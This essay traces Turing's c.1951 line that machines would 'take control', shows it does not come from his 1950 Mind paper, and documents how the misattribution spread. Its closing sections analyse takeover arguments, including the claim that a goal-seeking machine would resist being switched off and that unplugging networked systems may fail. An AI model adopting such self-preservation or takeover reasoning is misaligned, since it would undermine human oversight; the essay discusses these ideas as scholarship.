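# Turing's line about machines taking control and its misattribution to his 1950 paper

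## Where does the sentence come from?

In a talk from about 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954), one of the founders of computer science, said that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Some writers wrongly cite the remark to his best-known paper on machine intelligence, published in 1950.

By then Turing was Reader in Mathematics at the University of Manchester, a rank just below professor, which he held from 1948 until his death (Gonçalves, 2023, *Irony with a Point*). In the 1930s he had described an imaginary machine that could carry out any calculation for which someone could write down the rules. He had broken German ciphers during the war and then designed a computer for the National Physical Laboratory near London. Engineers at Manchester had built the world's first stored-program digital computer, one that keeps its instructions in memory along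 with its data (The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, *The Turing Test, 1950*). Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, dates the first small test machine to June 1948, a fuller prototype to April 1949 and its replacement, the Ferranti Mark 1, to February 1951. Turing used the Manchester computer for his own research.

### Three texts that readers confuse

Turing's sentence about machines taking control comes from his 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. The lecture is easy to confuse with two other texts from the same period in which he presented his views on thinking machines to the public. One is his famous 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950 and introduced the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. The other is *Can Digital Computers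 Think?*, a radio talk broadcast in May 1951.

The BBC aired that talk on 15 May 1951 on the Third Programme, its highbrow radio service, and repeated it on 3 July. By Jones's dates it was the third of five talks by British computing pioneers, although Turing's mother remembered it as the second. Turing defended the view that "it is not altogether unreasonable to describe digital computers as brains". He based his argument on what he called universality, meaning that a digital computer with the right program can reproduce the output of any other calculating machine. So if a brain is a kind of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing admitted that this assumes the brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation, at least in principle. The computer would also need at least a hundred times the Manchester machine's storage, by his estimate, and a program that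 nobody yet knew how to write.

Towards the end of the broadcast, Turing considered machines that might think more intelligently than people. He called the danger remote but thought that, if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. The sentence about machines taking control is not in this passage, but a reader who half remembers the passage could easily confuse it with the end of the 1951 lecture.

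### What Turing said in the 1951 lecture

Turing begins with the slogan "You cannot make a machine to think for you" and says he will question it. He grants that everyday experience favours it, since most commercial machinery does one job over and over. But logicians already knew that machines could, in theory, do things such as check formal proofs. He says the sceptic needs a subtler argument against these machines, and he supplies one from Gödel's theorem. It holds that however such a machine is built, there will be cases where it gives no answer and a mathematician could.

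Turing replies that the Gödel argument concerns a machine that never makes mistakes, whereas mathematicians do make them. He believes this risk is inseparable from their ability to find entirely new methods. He therefore proposes machines that would "simulate the behaviour of the human mind very closely", sometimes making mistakes and sometimes producing something new and interesting. He admits that he cannot make this claim exact. It would not be enough for a machine to eventually produce every true statement, because a machine that listed all possible statements would do that, and its verdicts would be worthless.

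As evidence, Turing wants a machine that learns from experience. Success on a fixed range of tests would not be enough, since a sufficiently elaborate machine could manage that and still repeat the same kind of mistake for ever. The learning machine would start out fairly simple and receive an education, communicating through a typewriter and spending most of its time on games such as chess and Go. Its builder could cheat by choosing lessons that merely assembled a structure planned in advance, which Turing considers almost as bad as hiding a man inside. To prevent this, he divides the work between two people. A competent schoolmaster teaches the machine but is not allowed to know in detail how it works. The mechanic who built it may repair it, or return it to an earlier state and ask for the lessons again, but may not teach. Turing adds that nobody would bother with this rule in the experimental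 stages, because its only use is to test the mechanic's honesty.

He then sketches how the pupil might work. Its memory would be a chronological list of everything said to it or by it, together with its moves in games. It would also keep "indexes of experiences". One might list words alphabetically with the times of their use, and another might hold patterns of stones from parts of a Go board. To make a choice, the machine would look up the features of its present situation, find what it had done in similar situations, and choose based on how that had turned out. If the precedents conflicted, it could use a crude majority vote at first, and later it might study its own record and work out a better rule. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited the lecture for *The Essential Turing* (2004), observes that Turing mentions these indexes nowhere else in his writings.

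All this requires the machine to tell a good outcome from a bad one, so Turing gives the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In time the machine would come to treat other things as desirable or undesirable because they had so often accompanied one of the keys. For example, a show of anger from the schoolmaster might make the cane unnecessary.

The last component is a "random element", a tape of 0s and 1s in equal numbers that the machine uses to make choices, so that its experiences would not wholly determine its behaviour. The tape would also be useful in experiments, because the experimenter could fake some of the entries to steer the machine's development. If he fixed ten entries, about one machine in 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) with an unfaked tape would make the same ten choices by chance. Turing concludes that roughly that proportion of machines, or more, would develop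 as far as the faked one, but he concedes that "degree of development" is too subjective for the figure to be accurate.

Only in the final paragraph does he ask what would follow if people built such machines, and he assumes "for the sake of argument" that they can. He expects great opposition, unless religious toleration has advanced a long way since Galileo, and he expects it too from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. The intellectuals would probably be mistaken, he thinks. They would have plenty to do in working out what the machines meant and in trying to keep up with them, for once machine thinking had started it would probably soon leave human powers behind. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits in conversation with one another. Then he says:

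> "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control"

The sentence continues after a comma, where Turing adds that the machines would take control in the manner of *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel. The lecture ends with that title.

### The occasion and the date

King's College, Cambridge, which holds Turing's typescripts, catalogues the text as a lecture to the "'51 Society" at Manchester and dates it "c. 1951". Copeland identifies the '51 Society as a radio discussion programme that the BBC Home Service made in its Manchester studio and named after the year it first went on air. Each week a guest gave a talk and a panel discussed it. The regular panellists included the philosopher Michael Polanyi, the young mathematician Peter Hilton, and Max Newman, the professor of mathematics who had brought computing to Manchester. Copeland got these details from Hilton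 in an interview in June 2001, so they depend on one participant's memory after half a century.

The BBC did broadcast a programme called *The Fifty-One Society*. A catalogue record lists *National Superiority and Inferiority* (1958) as a 45-minute episode, transmitted on the Home Service in the North Region. It is harder to establish whether Turing's talk was broadcast. *The Essential Turing* prints the lecture with permission from both the BBC and Turing's estate, which suggests that the BBC was involved. Gonçalves counts the lecture as one of two BBC broadcasts Turing made in 1951, but gives an exact date only for the one in May.

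Other records give less support to the idea that the talk was broadcast. King's College describes the typescript of the May talk as that of a broadcast and gives the service and date, but describes this one simply as a lecture. Copeland also called it a lecture when he published the text, before the interview with Hilton, under the title *A Lecture and Two Radio Broadcasts on Machine Intelligence by Alan Turing*. In *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (2016), Jones lists BBC talks on computers and brains from 1946 to 1956 for which texts survive. The list includes Turing's talk of May 1951 and a panel discussion he joined in January 1952, but not the '51 Society talk. That omission proves little, since Jones calls the list selective and a regional discussion programme could easily be left out. The BBC's written archives are also incomplete. They hold transcripts of several *Fifty-One Society*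 episodes, but searchers could not find the one from 1958.

The talk was probably a broadcast, or at least a recording for one, but none of these sources gives a transmission date, which is why careful editors keep the "c." in front of 1951. If Turing wrote the talk for the programme, he can hardly have delivered it before that year, and the latest possible date is June 1954, when he died. In *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a chapter of her reissued biography of Turing, his mother, Sara Turing, calls the talk of 15 May 1951 his first broadcast. If she was right, and the '51 Society talk did air, it aired after that date. People would then have heard the two talks in the reverse of their usual order in print.

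### Typescripts, printings and a missing phrase

Sara Turing was also the first to publish the lecture in a book, her biography *Alan M. Turing* (Heffer, Cambridge, 1959). The text is on pages 128 to 134 and, according to Copeland, contains some errors. The take-control sentence was thus in print under the right title within five years of Turing's death. *Philosophia Mathematica* printed the lecture in 1996, on pages 256 to 260 of its fourth volume. *A Lecture and Two Radio Broadcasts on Machine Intelligence by Alan Turing* (Copeland, 1995) contains a new edition, prepared from the typescript for the series *Machine Intelligence*; bibliographies date that volume to either 1995 or 1999. Copeland reused this edition in *The Essential Turing*, where the take-control sentence is on page 475.

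The 1996 and 2004 printings differ shortly before the sentence about machines taking control, where Turing says that the intellectuals would have plenty to do. In the 2004 text, they would be "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say" and trying to keep their own intelligence up to the machines' standard. The 1996 text mentions only the second task.

Copeland's notes largely explain this. He worked from a copy marked "Typist's Typescript", in which the phrase is not typed. Someone had added it by hand and written in the margin that it came from Turing's own typescript. Evidently the typist skipped the words and a later reader restored them. The grammar supports this, because the typed text continues with "i.e.", which has nothing to explain without the phrase. Both versions could have survived among the several copies at King's College. One file holds a ten-page typescript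 and a carbon copy numbered 96 to 101, and another holds a further typescript, of six sheets, of Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). The 1996 text presumably descends from a copy without the correction, though the catalogue does not show which one. The fuller wording is more likely to be what Turing wrote. The take-control sentence is the same in both versions.

People who quote the lecture variously call it a talk, an essay, an article or a paper. Turing is partly responsible, since in his opening lines he refers to "this paper", and the 1996 printing put it in a scholarly journal with volume and page numbers like any other article. "Paper" is thus a defensible description of the 1951 lecture, but it makes it easier to take the lecture for the paper in *Mind*. A citation avoids the trouble if it gives the title in full, keeps the approximate date of the talk separate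 from the date of the book, and points to the page:

> A. M. Turing, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" (c. 1951), in B. Jack Copeland (ed.), *The Essential Turing* (Oxford University Press, 2004), pp. 472–475, at p. 475.

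## What does the 1950 paper say about machines overtaking people?

Turing's sentence about machines taking control does not appear in the 1950 paper (*Mind*, volume 59, pages 433–460). Neither does the phrase about machines outstripping "our feeble powers", which he used shortly before that sentence in the 1951 lecture. In the 1950 paper, Turing uses the word "control" four times, all on page 437, and each time he means the part of a computer that makes it carry out its instructions correctly and in the right order.

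### How to check the text

Anyone with the full text of the paper can repeat this check. Single words are the best search terms, because a line break can hide a longer phrase. "Outstrip" and "feeble" should give no results, and "control" should give only four, all on page 437. A search for "commanding", which appears on page 444, will show whether the file is searchable.

Scans need more care, because the software that converts page images to text makes mistakes. One scan of the original pages has "Tubing" for Turing's name and "mgrilling" for "signalling". If a search of such a file finds nothing, the reader still has to look at the pages.

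Reprints can also cause confusion. *The Essential Turing* contains both the 1950 paper (pages 441–464) and the 1951 lecture (pages 472–475), so a search of the whole book will find the take-control sentence, but in the lecture rather than the paper. The book's page numbers also overlap with those of *Mind*. The paper ends on page 460 of *Mind*, so a reference to page 475 cannot be to that printing. On page 460 of the book, Turing is still proposing to program a child's mind. According to The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, James Newman changed the paper's title to "Can a Machine Think?" without saying so when he reprinted it in his 1956 anthology *The World of Mathematics*.

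### What the paper is about

Turing replaces the question "Can machines think?" with one he considers less ambiguous. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. Turing asks what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He spends the first three of the paper's seven sections on the game and on his decision to admit only digital computers. In the next two he explains how these computers work and why they are universal, the property on which he would base the May 1951 broadcast. Section 6, nearly half the paper, contains his forecast and his replies to nine objections. He believes that in about fifty years computers will play so well that an average interrogator will have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes (p. 442). In the last section he discusses machines that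 learn and offers what positive evidence he has. In an introduction to the paper, Copeland quotes Turing's friend, the logician Robin Gandy, who thought Turing intended the paper less as deep philosophy than as "propaganda" for taking intelligent computers seriously.

The imitation game gives Turing little reason to discuss machines that outperform people. A machine wins by passing for human, so it has to hide anything it does better. Turing says it would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal it (p. 448). In one sample exchange, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low (p. 434).

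### The passages that come closest

In the 1950 paper, Turing comes closest to the subject of machines taking control on page 444, under the heading "The 'Heads in the Sand' Objection". He imagines opponents who say that the consequences of machines thinking would be "too dreadful", and who therefore hope and believe that machines cannot think. He says that few people express this view so openly, but that the feeling affects most people who think about the question. He writes that people like to believe Man is superior to the rest of creation, and would like it best if he were necessarily superior, "for then there is no danger of him losing his commanding position". Turing expects the feeling to be strong in intellectuals, because they value thinking more highly than others do. He does not think the argument is substantial enough to need refuting. He says consolation would be more appropriate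 and suggests looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

Turing is explaining here why people refuse to believe in thinking machines. He never says what the dreadful consequences would be, but he does not call the fear groundless. Man could lose a "commanding position" just by no longer being the cleverest creature, even if no machine gave orders. People usually offer consolation for a loss they think is real, so a reader may suspect that Turing expected one. That would fit what he said about a year later, but he does not commit himself to that view in the 1950 paper.

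Later summaries can make the passage seem more explicit than it is. *The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes under this objection the worries that machines might supplant or dominate us, or take over the universe and enslave or exterminate us. These are reasonable ways to fill out the objection, but Turing mentions none of them. A reader who knows the passage only from such a summary could easily believe that he discussed a takeover in the 1950 paper.

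On page 445 Turing compares the cleverness of people and machines while answering an argument from mathematical logic. He uses a version based on a result of his own, and he returns to the argument in the 1951 lecture. Someone who catches a machine out with a question it is bound to get wrong may feel superior to it, but Turing replies that the triumph is only over that one machine. He says there might be people cleverer than any given machine, but there might be "other machines cleverer again, and so on". This leaves room for machines cleverer than a particular person. However, Turing is making a point about logic, and he does not say how likely such machines are or what they would do.

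Four pages later, Turing says that a computer could help to write its own programs and, by observing the results of its behaviour, change them "so as to achieve some purpose more effectively" (p. 449). He expects this in the near future. He is replying to people who say that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought. He does not suggest that the machine would keep improving indefinitely, as readers today may imagine, or that it would choose its own purpose.

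Turing returns to an objection from Ada Lovelace, who wrote that Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, could not originate anything. On that view, an idea put into a machine has an effect that soon dies away, like the sound of a piano string after the hammer strikes it. Turing's other comparison, on page 454, is with an atomic pile, an early name for a nuclear reactor. If the pile is below a critical size, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that fades. In a large enough pile, the disturbance will very likely keep growing until it destroys the whole pile.

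Turing thinks that most human minds are "sub-critical", meaning that an idea put to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion are "super-critical", and one idea may lead them to a whole theory. The threshold is one because a chain of ideas can keep growing only if each idea produces, on average, more than one other. Turing then asks, "Can a machine be made to be super-critical?"

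In Turing's comparison, ideas multiply within a single mind. It is not a forecast of runaway machine intelligence, though the destruction of the large pile may suggest one. Some people already have super-critical minds, and nothing in the comparison puts a super-critical machine above them. Turing also doesn't answer his question of whether a machine can be made super-critical. On the next page he says that this comparison, and another that likens the mind to an onion, are not meant as convincing arguments but are "recitations tending to produce belief".

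Turing proposes programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. He hopes that an experimenter who tries one design after another could get results faster than evolution did (p. 456). He adds that the machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant" of how it works internally, but may still predict its behaviour with some success (pp. 458–459). In ordinary computing, by contrast, the user tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing takes the teacher's ignorance as evidence against the view that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

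Turing does not conclude from this passage that machines will take control, though it could support that conclusion, since people may well fail to control a machine they do not understand. The pupil he has just described is obedient. Its store might contain the propositions that everything the teacher says is true and that the teacher has said "Do your homework now". From these the machine could derive an order to itself, and its construction would make it start the homework automatically (pp. 457–458). Turing observes that the orders it can obey are bound to be rather intellectual, since it has no limbs. He thinks intelligence requires some departure from the complete discipline of computation, but only "a rather slight one" (p. 459).

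Turing looks furthest ahead on page 460, where he hopes that machines will eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". This is a weaker claim than the one in his 1951 lecture, where machines outstrip people, because it leaves open who would win. The competition is also limited to intellectual work, and a machine could excel at that without governing anyone. He then discusses where to start. One could begin with an abstract activity such as chess, or give a machine the best sense organs that money can buy and teach it English, and he recommends trying both. He ends the paper by saying that we can see only a short distance ahead, but that there is plenty to do.

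### What the two texts share

Despite these differences, a reader who knows the 1950 paper will find much of the 1951 lecture familiar.

| Shared element | 1950 paper | 1951 lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and punishment | Signals make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it has just done, but can be only part of its teaching (p. 457) | The schoolmaster has one key for pleasure and one for pain |
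| Random element | The throw of a die, or an electronic equivalent, helps the machine search for behaviour that satisfies its teacher (pp. 438, 459) | A tape of 0s and 1s helps the machine make choices |
| Galileo | In his time, biblical texts seemed enough to refute Copernicus (pp. 443–444) | Without greater religious toleration than in his time, people would strongly oppose the machines |
| Intellectuals' resistance | They are more inclined to believe in human superiority because they prize thinking (p. 444) | They fear losing their jobs |
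| Samuel Butler | *Erewhon* is in the bibliography (p. 460) | *Erewhon* is in the take-control sentence itself |

Parts of the lecture read like a new version of the 1950 paper's last section because both discuss teaching and randomness. Both texts also mention Galileo and intellectuals, which gives them a similar tone, but Turing uses these references for different purposes. In the paper, he is explaining why people deny that machines could think. By the end of the lecture, he has assumed that they could and is asking who would object to building them and what would happen afterwards. The sentence about machines taking control is part of that later discussion, which does not appear in the 1950 paper.

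Butler is the strongest link between the two. A scan of the original printing confirms that Turing listed *Erewhon* in his bibliography as "London, 1865", with a reference to chapters 23, 24 and 25, "The Book of the Machines". (The machine-read text that has "Tubing" also wrongly gives the year as 1866.) Turing's date is wrong, since the novel came out in 1872. Butler says in *Erewhon* that only four detached pieces of the book existed before 1870. But he published an early version of the material on machines in a London paper in July 1865, which may be the source of Turing's date.

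Turing does not discuss Butler in the paper, and Butler's name and the title *Erewhon* appear only in the bibliography. Turing explains in a footnote on page 444 that authors' names in italics refer to this bibliography, which has nine entries, including one for a paper of his own. He names every listed author except Butler at least once in the text or footnotes, though Bertrand Russell appears only in a footnote about Thomas Aquinas. One anthology reprint of the paper (pages 11–35) omits the bibliography, so a reader with only that copy would find no mention of Butler.

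Turing may have cut a remark about Butler and forgotten to remove the entry. The *Mind* printing does contain some leftovers from an earlier draft, such as cross-references to pages 21, 24 and 25, which Copeland takes to be pages of the typescript. But the typescript has not survived, so nobody can check whether it included such a remark. Even if it did, the sentence about machines taking control would still not be in the published paper.

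The bibliography can therefore mislead someone who makes only a quick check. A writer may remember that Turing mentioned *Erewhon* when he spoke of machines taking control, open the 1950 paper, and see *Erewhon* on the last page. The confusion is understandable, but anyone who cites *Mind* for the sentence should first have looked for it there, which takes a few seconds with a search for the word "control".

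## How did the wrong citation arise and spread?

In late December 2021 John Naughton, a technology columnist for the British Sunday newspaper the *Observer*, attributed Turing's sentence about machines taking control to the 1950 paper. He was writing about that year's Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series. The lecturer was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. Naughton wrote that Russell began his first lecture with lines from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* about machines outstripping our feeble powers and taking control.

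No correction to the column is known. A Portuguese translation appeared in January 2022. Translators normally work from the article alone, so a wrong citation will carry over unless someone checks it against Turing's own writing.

Naughton's account also implies that Russell himself named the 1950 paper as the source, but the evidence is against this.

### What Russell's listeners wrote down

The lecture was *The Biggest Event in Human History*, recorded at the Alan Turing Institute in London and first broadcast on BBC Radio 4 on 1 December 2021. At least three other people who wrote about Russell's lectures quoted the sentence, and they disagree about when Turing said it.

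A writer for the British magazine *Prospect* attended the recording. The writer's article, *How dangerous is AI?* (22 December 2021), introduces the 1950 paper, adds that Turing saw how profound the consequences of success would be, and then quotes the passage as something he said "at the time". Readers will naturally assume the passage comes from the paper, although the writer doesn't explicitly say so.

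Richard Fitton, a retired family doctor, posted notes on the lectures to a health information forum on 16 January 2022. The notes, *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (Fitton, 2022), date the passage to 1936. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) published a commentary on the lectures that gives the correct year, 1951, but slightly misquotes the passage as "we should expect the machines to take control", omitting "have to" before "expect".

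Some of these writers probably took the passage from Russell's lecture or its transcript, since it is unlikely that they all shortened Turing's text in the same way independently. Turing's passage opens with "It seems probable that", and a sentence about the machines not dying and sharpening their wits comes before "At some stage". Naughton and Fitton both start at "Once the machine thinking method had started" and skip that sentence without marking the gap. The *Prospect* version also starts at "Once". Dropping the opening words changes the meaning, because Turing described the machines' rapid advance as probable and the shortened quotation predicts it without qualification.

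Fitton's notes also show how a listener can merge separate parts of a lecture. Directly after the take-control sentence, Fitton puts a definition of human intelligence inside the quotation from Turing, based on how well people's actions are likely to serve their aims. That definition is Russell's, and he defined machine intelligence in nearly the same way in an essay published a few months later. The year 1936 probably came from elsewhere too, since it is the date of Turing's paper on the imaginary computing machine.

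Something similar may have happened to Naughton. He says that Turing introduced machine learning in the 1950 paper, and *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) cites the paper for the same point. For the take-control sentence, the essay cites the 1951 lecture, giving its title and its reference number in the Turing Digital Archive. If Russell mentioned both works in his Reith Lecture, Naughton could easily have merged them when writing his column from memory or notes. This is conjecture, but it could be checked against the BBC's published transcript of the Reith Lecture.

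Russell's other uses of the line support this reading. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, he dates it to 1951. The website Science Norway printed his speech at a 2024 banquet for the Kavli Prizes, *What will happen if we succeed with artificial intelligence?*, under a summary that also gives 1951, though the quotation there has changed to "We should expect that machines will take control". The only example from before the Reith Lecture, in slides for a Berkeley course in spring 2021, *The Future of AI*, is less helpful because Russell gave no source for the passage. So there is good evidence of what he believed soon after the lecture, but only indirect evidence of what he told the audience.

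Even Russell's careful citation contains a small slip. He says in the essay that Turing spoke to "a learned society in Manchester", a natural reading of the archive's "'51 Society", but Copeland identifies the '51 Society as a radio discussion programme.

### Sentences from two talks joined together

The passage in *Prospect* also combines two of Turing's talks from 1951 and attributes the result to his 1950 paper. Between the line about our feeble powers and the one about taking control, it includes the sentence "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do", which Turing said in the May 1951 broadcast.

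Six years earlier, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who has written widely on Turing, had put lines from the same two talks side by side in *Mocking AI Panic*, an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* (Proudfoot, 2015). She first distinguishes the talks, attributing one quotation to Turing's "first BBC radio talk" and another to "another talk". In the next paragraph, she quotes his remark that the danger, if it comes at all, will almost certainly come "within the next millennium". She introduces the next quotation, the take-control sentence, with "And then, he said".

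The remark about the millennium comes from the May 1951 broadcast and the rest from the 1951 lecture. Proudfoot names no work for either at this point, so she has not misattributed anything. But she joins the two with "And then" into a single forecast that machines will take control within a thousand years. Turing never put it that way. In the lecture he says only "at some stage", and in the broadcast he discusses the danger that machines might surpass us in intelligence, not the danger that they might take control.

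Loose labels make the two talks easier to mix up. A catalogue record for the broadcast of 15 May 1951 is titled *A Transcript of Turing's Lecture*, so even "Turing's 1951 lecture" can mean either text unless the writer gives the talk's title.

### The Longterm Wiki

The clearest case of the error is in the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on the risks of AI. As of February 2026, its page *Early Warnings (1950s-2000)*, last updated on 23 December 2025, had a section headed "The First Warning (1950)". The section quotes the passage from the 1951 lecture under the title of the 1950 paper and labels it the "key passage".

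The page also states that "Turing wrote this in 1950" and repeats the year in its closing table of important figures. Its list of Turing's insights mixes the two works. The list includes the idea that machines might surprise us, which he discusses in the 1950 paper, and the idea that human control might not last, which he does not discuss there.

By June 2026 the wiki's editors had moved the quotation to the 1951 lecture. The page's history includes an audit for errors and "hallucinations" (false statements produced by language models), during which the editors fixed false attributions. The log does not list this quotation. It is reasonable to infer that the audit caught it, but someone could have corrected it separately.

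### Correct, wrong and unsourced uses

Several writers attributed Turing's line about machines taking control correctly. An article in the technology magazine Information Age attributes it to "a talk in 1951", then quotes the last line of the 1950 paper, with a slight error, and gives that paper's title and year.

Other pages give no source that readers could check. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, quotes the passage in a preview copy of its *Quotes* page. The page gives Turing's name, a portrait and a description of him as the father of computer science, but no title or date for the source. The version on PauseAI's home page is shorter and also lacks a title and date. The Turing Digital Archive's *Turing Quotes* follows each quotation with a document number and the number of the scanned image, so anyone can look at the original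 page.

| Writer and date | Source given for the sentence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Proudfoot, June 2015 | None at that point | Unsourced, and joined to a line from the May 1951 broadcast |
| Russell, course slides, spring 2021 | None | Unsourced |
| Prospect, 22 December 2021 | "At the time" of the 1950 paper | Wrong by implication; no known correction |
| Naughton, late December 2021 | The 1950 paper | Wrong; no known correction |
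| Fitton, 16 January 2022 | 1936, no work named | Wrong; no known correction |
| APC, undated | 1951, no work named | Right year, altered wording |
| Russell, essay, spring 2022 | The 1951 lecture, with archive reference | Correct |
| Wladawsky-Berger, June 2022 | A lecture in 1951 | Right year, altered setting (see below) |
| Russell, speech, 2024 | 1951 | Right year, altered wording in the summary |
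| *AI: What If We Succeed?*, undated | 1951 | Right year |
| Longterm Wiki, December 2025 | The 1950 paper | Wrong; corrected by June 2026 |
| Information Age, undated | A talk in 1951 | Correct |
| PauseAI, quotations page and home page, undated | Turing's name only | Unsourced |

These cases are the ones that were easy to find, so they cannot show how common the error is. Four of the entries come from Russell and four more from people writing about his Reith Lectures, so the sample provides a good deal of evidence about one route by which the quotation spread and very little about any other. It contains no books or parliamentary debates.

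### Why the mistake happens

The most obvious explanation is the fame of the 1950 paper. People who don't know where the quotation comes from may credit it to the Turing text they know best. Both writers who name a wrong work name that paper, and nobody in the sample credits a line from the paper to the little-known lecture. Fitton's error loosely fits too, because Turing's other celebrated paper dates from 1936. However, this pattern rests on very few cases.

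The wrong citation could have begun with a mistyped year, but no case in the sample shows this. One writer could have typed 1950 instead of 1951, and the next could then have added the title that goes with "Turing, 1950". Naughton and the wiki's editors both gave the title of the 1950 paper, so if a typo started the error, it happened earlier, in a text that neither of them mentions.

Some slides and campaign pages quote the passage with Turing's name but no source, so anyone who copies it from them has to find or guess where it came from. The wiki's version has the same opening, omission and ending as the one on Russell's slides, so it may derive from an unsourced copy like that. But the match is weak evidence, because Russell made the same cut in his essay, where he gave the correct source, and anyone shortening the passage might well drop the same sentence.

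The best-documented explanation is second-hand citation, in which a writer relies on someone else's report of a source without opening it. Naughton said that he was reporting Russell's use of the line. Irving Wladawsky-Berger provides an even clearer example, because his retelling can be compared with his source. In his essay, Russell asks what happens if AI succeeds, remarks that few people in the field consider the question, and says that Turing "answered" it in a lecture in 1951. Wladawsky-Berger (2022), summarising the essay on his blog, has Turing speak "while answering a question during a lecture". This single retelling kept the date but turned Russell's rhetorical question into a real one from the audience, for which there is no evidence.

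In *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury tried to measure how often researchers cite papers they haven't read. They looked at misprints in citations, because a person who copies a reference from another paper's bibliography also copies any misprint in it, whereas a person who types it out from the original may make a new one. Their main example was a well-known physics paper with about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained misprints, but only 45 of the misprints were different, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Dividing 45 by 196 gives a rough estimate that 23 per cent of citers had gone to the original, and they concluded that only about one in five had read it.

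That conclusion is stronger than the method allows. Researchers may read a paper carefully and still copy the reference from somewhere else to save typing. The misprints do show that copying is common, and that people who copy a reference seldom check it.

The same method could be used to trace citations of the 1950 paper. In the endnotes to his essay, Russell places it in volume 56 of *Mind*, on pages 43 to 60, when it is in volume 59, on pages 433 to 460. If those wrong numbers turned up in a later bibliography, they would almost certainly have come from his, because two people are unlikely to invent the same ones. The misattribution of the take-control sentence is much less useful for tracing copying, since two people could easily both guess that a famous remark by Turing comes from his most famous paper. Its appearance in Naughton's column and again in the wiki four years later is therefore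 no evidence that one came from the other.

Language models may now help to spread such errors, but they are very unlikely to have started this one, because Naughton's column came out almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is more plausible that a model introduced the error on the wiki, whose editors were looking for hallucinations when they fixed the false attributions. But a person could have made the same mistake, so this does not establish that a model wrote that part of the page.

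In a 2025 study in *JMIR Mental Health*, Jake Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write six literature reviews on mental disorders. Of the 176 references it produced, 35 (about 20 per cent) were to works that do not exist. Of the 141 real references, 64 contained errors, most often in the identifier that links to the article. These rates may be higher or lower for newer models.

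The study also measured a different kind of failure from the wiki's error. An automatic check that a reference exists would catch an invented article but not the wiki's citation, because Turing did write the 1950 paper and the wiki gave its title and year correctly.

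## What did Turing mean, and does the wrong source matter?

Turing's argument takes up only the last few sentences of the 1951 lecture. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that thinking machines are possible and that people build them.
2. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon outstrip human powers.
3. The machines would not die.
4. They could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other.
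5. Therefore, at some stage, we should have to expect them to take control.

Turing's conclusion is a conditional forecast, because he only assumes the first step and calls the second probable. The third and fourth steps may explain why the machines' lead would keep growing. A machine could keep adding to its skill, whereas much of a human expert's skill is lost when the expert dies. Machines that learn from each other would also no longer need a schoolmaster who knows more than they do.

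### From intelligence to control

These steps give some reason to expect machines much cleverer than people, but they don't show that such machines would take control. Clever people often work for less clever ones, and Turing could imagine machines doing the same. In his May 1951 broadcast, he said that even if we could keep the machines "in a subservient position", perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, we should feel greatly humbled as a species. So the "therefore" in the lecture needs further premises.

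The machines would need a motive for taking control, some aim that control would help them achieve. The machine in the lecture has likes and dislikes, because its schoolmaster trains it with a pleasure key and a pain key. A clever enough machine might want to control those keys itself, though Turing doesn't say this. Russell and others have since argued that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. But a machine could resist being switched off without wanting to govern anyone.

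The machines would also need a way to take control. Turing's pupil, if it had just a typewriter, could affect the world only through people who acted on what it typed or equipment that people connected to it. People could also switch it off. Turing's nephew, Sir John Dermot Turing, argues in Information Age's *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* that pulling the plug would no longer work, because a system that can spread itself across a network is not in any one place. That is a serious point about modern computers, but it doesn't support the argument as Turing gave it in 1951.

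For machines to take control, people would also have to hand it over or fail to take it back in time. Turing expects great opposition to building the machines, but he doesn't say what the opponents would do once the machines existed. He also speaks of "the machines" as if they would act together. Conversation between them would make that possible, but machines trained by different schoolmasters might have different goals.

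A shorter argument for the conclusion uses an analogy with animals. People dominate other species largely because they are more intelligent, so a more intelligent species might dominate people. Turing makes a related comparison in the broadcast when he mentions that the pig or the rat might supersede us. The analogy gives some support to the forecast, but people also have the advantage of hands. People also design machines and can decide whether to switch them on, whereas no other animal has had that kind of control over people.

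### What the *Erewhon* clause adds

Turing's sentence about machines taking control ends with "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". People who quote the sentence usually drop this clause, which explains much of what he meant.

The narrator of Butler's novel visits a remote country whose people have given up nearly all complicated machinery and keep the remains in museums. An antiquary curious about the narrator's watch gives him the book that began a revolution some five hundred years earlier. Butler presents the narrator's translation as "The Book of the Machines".

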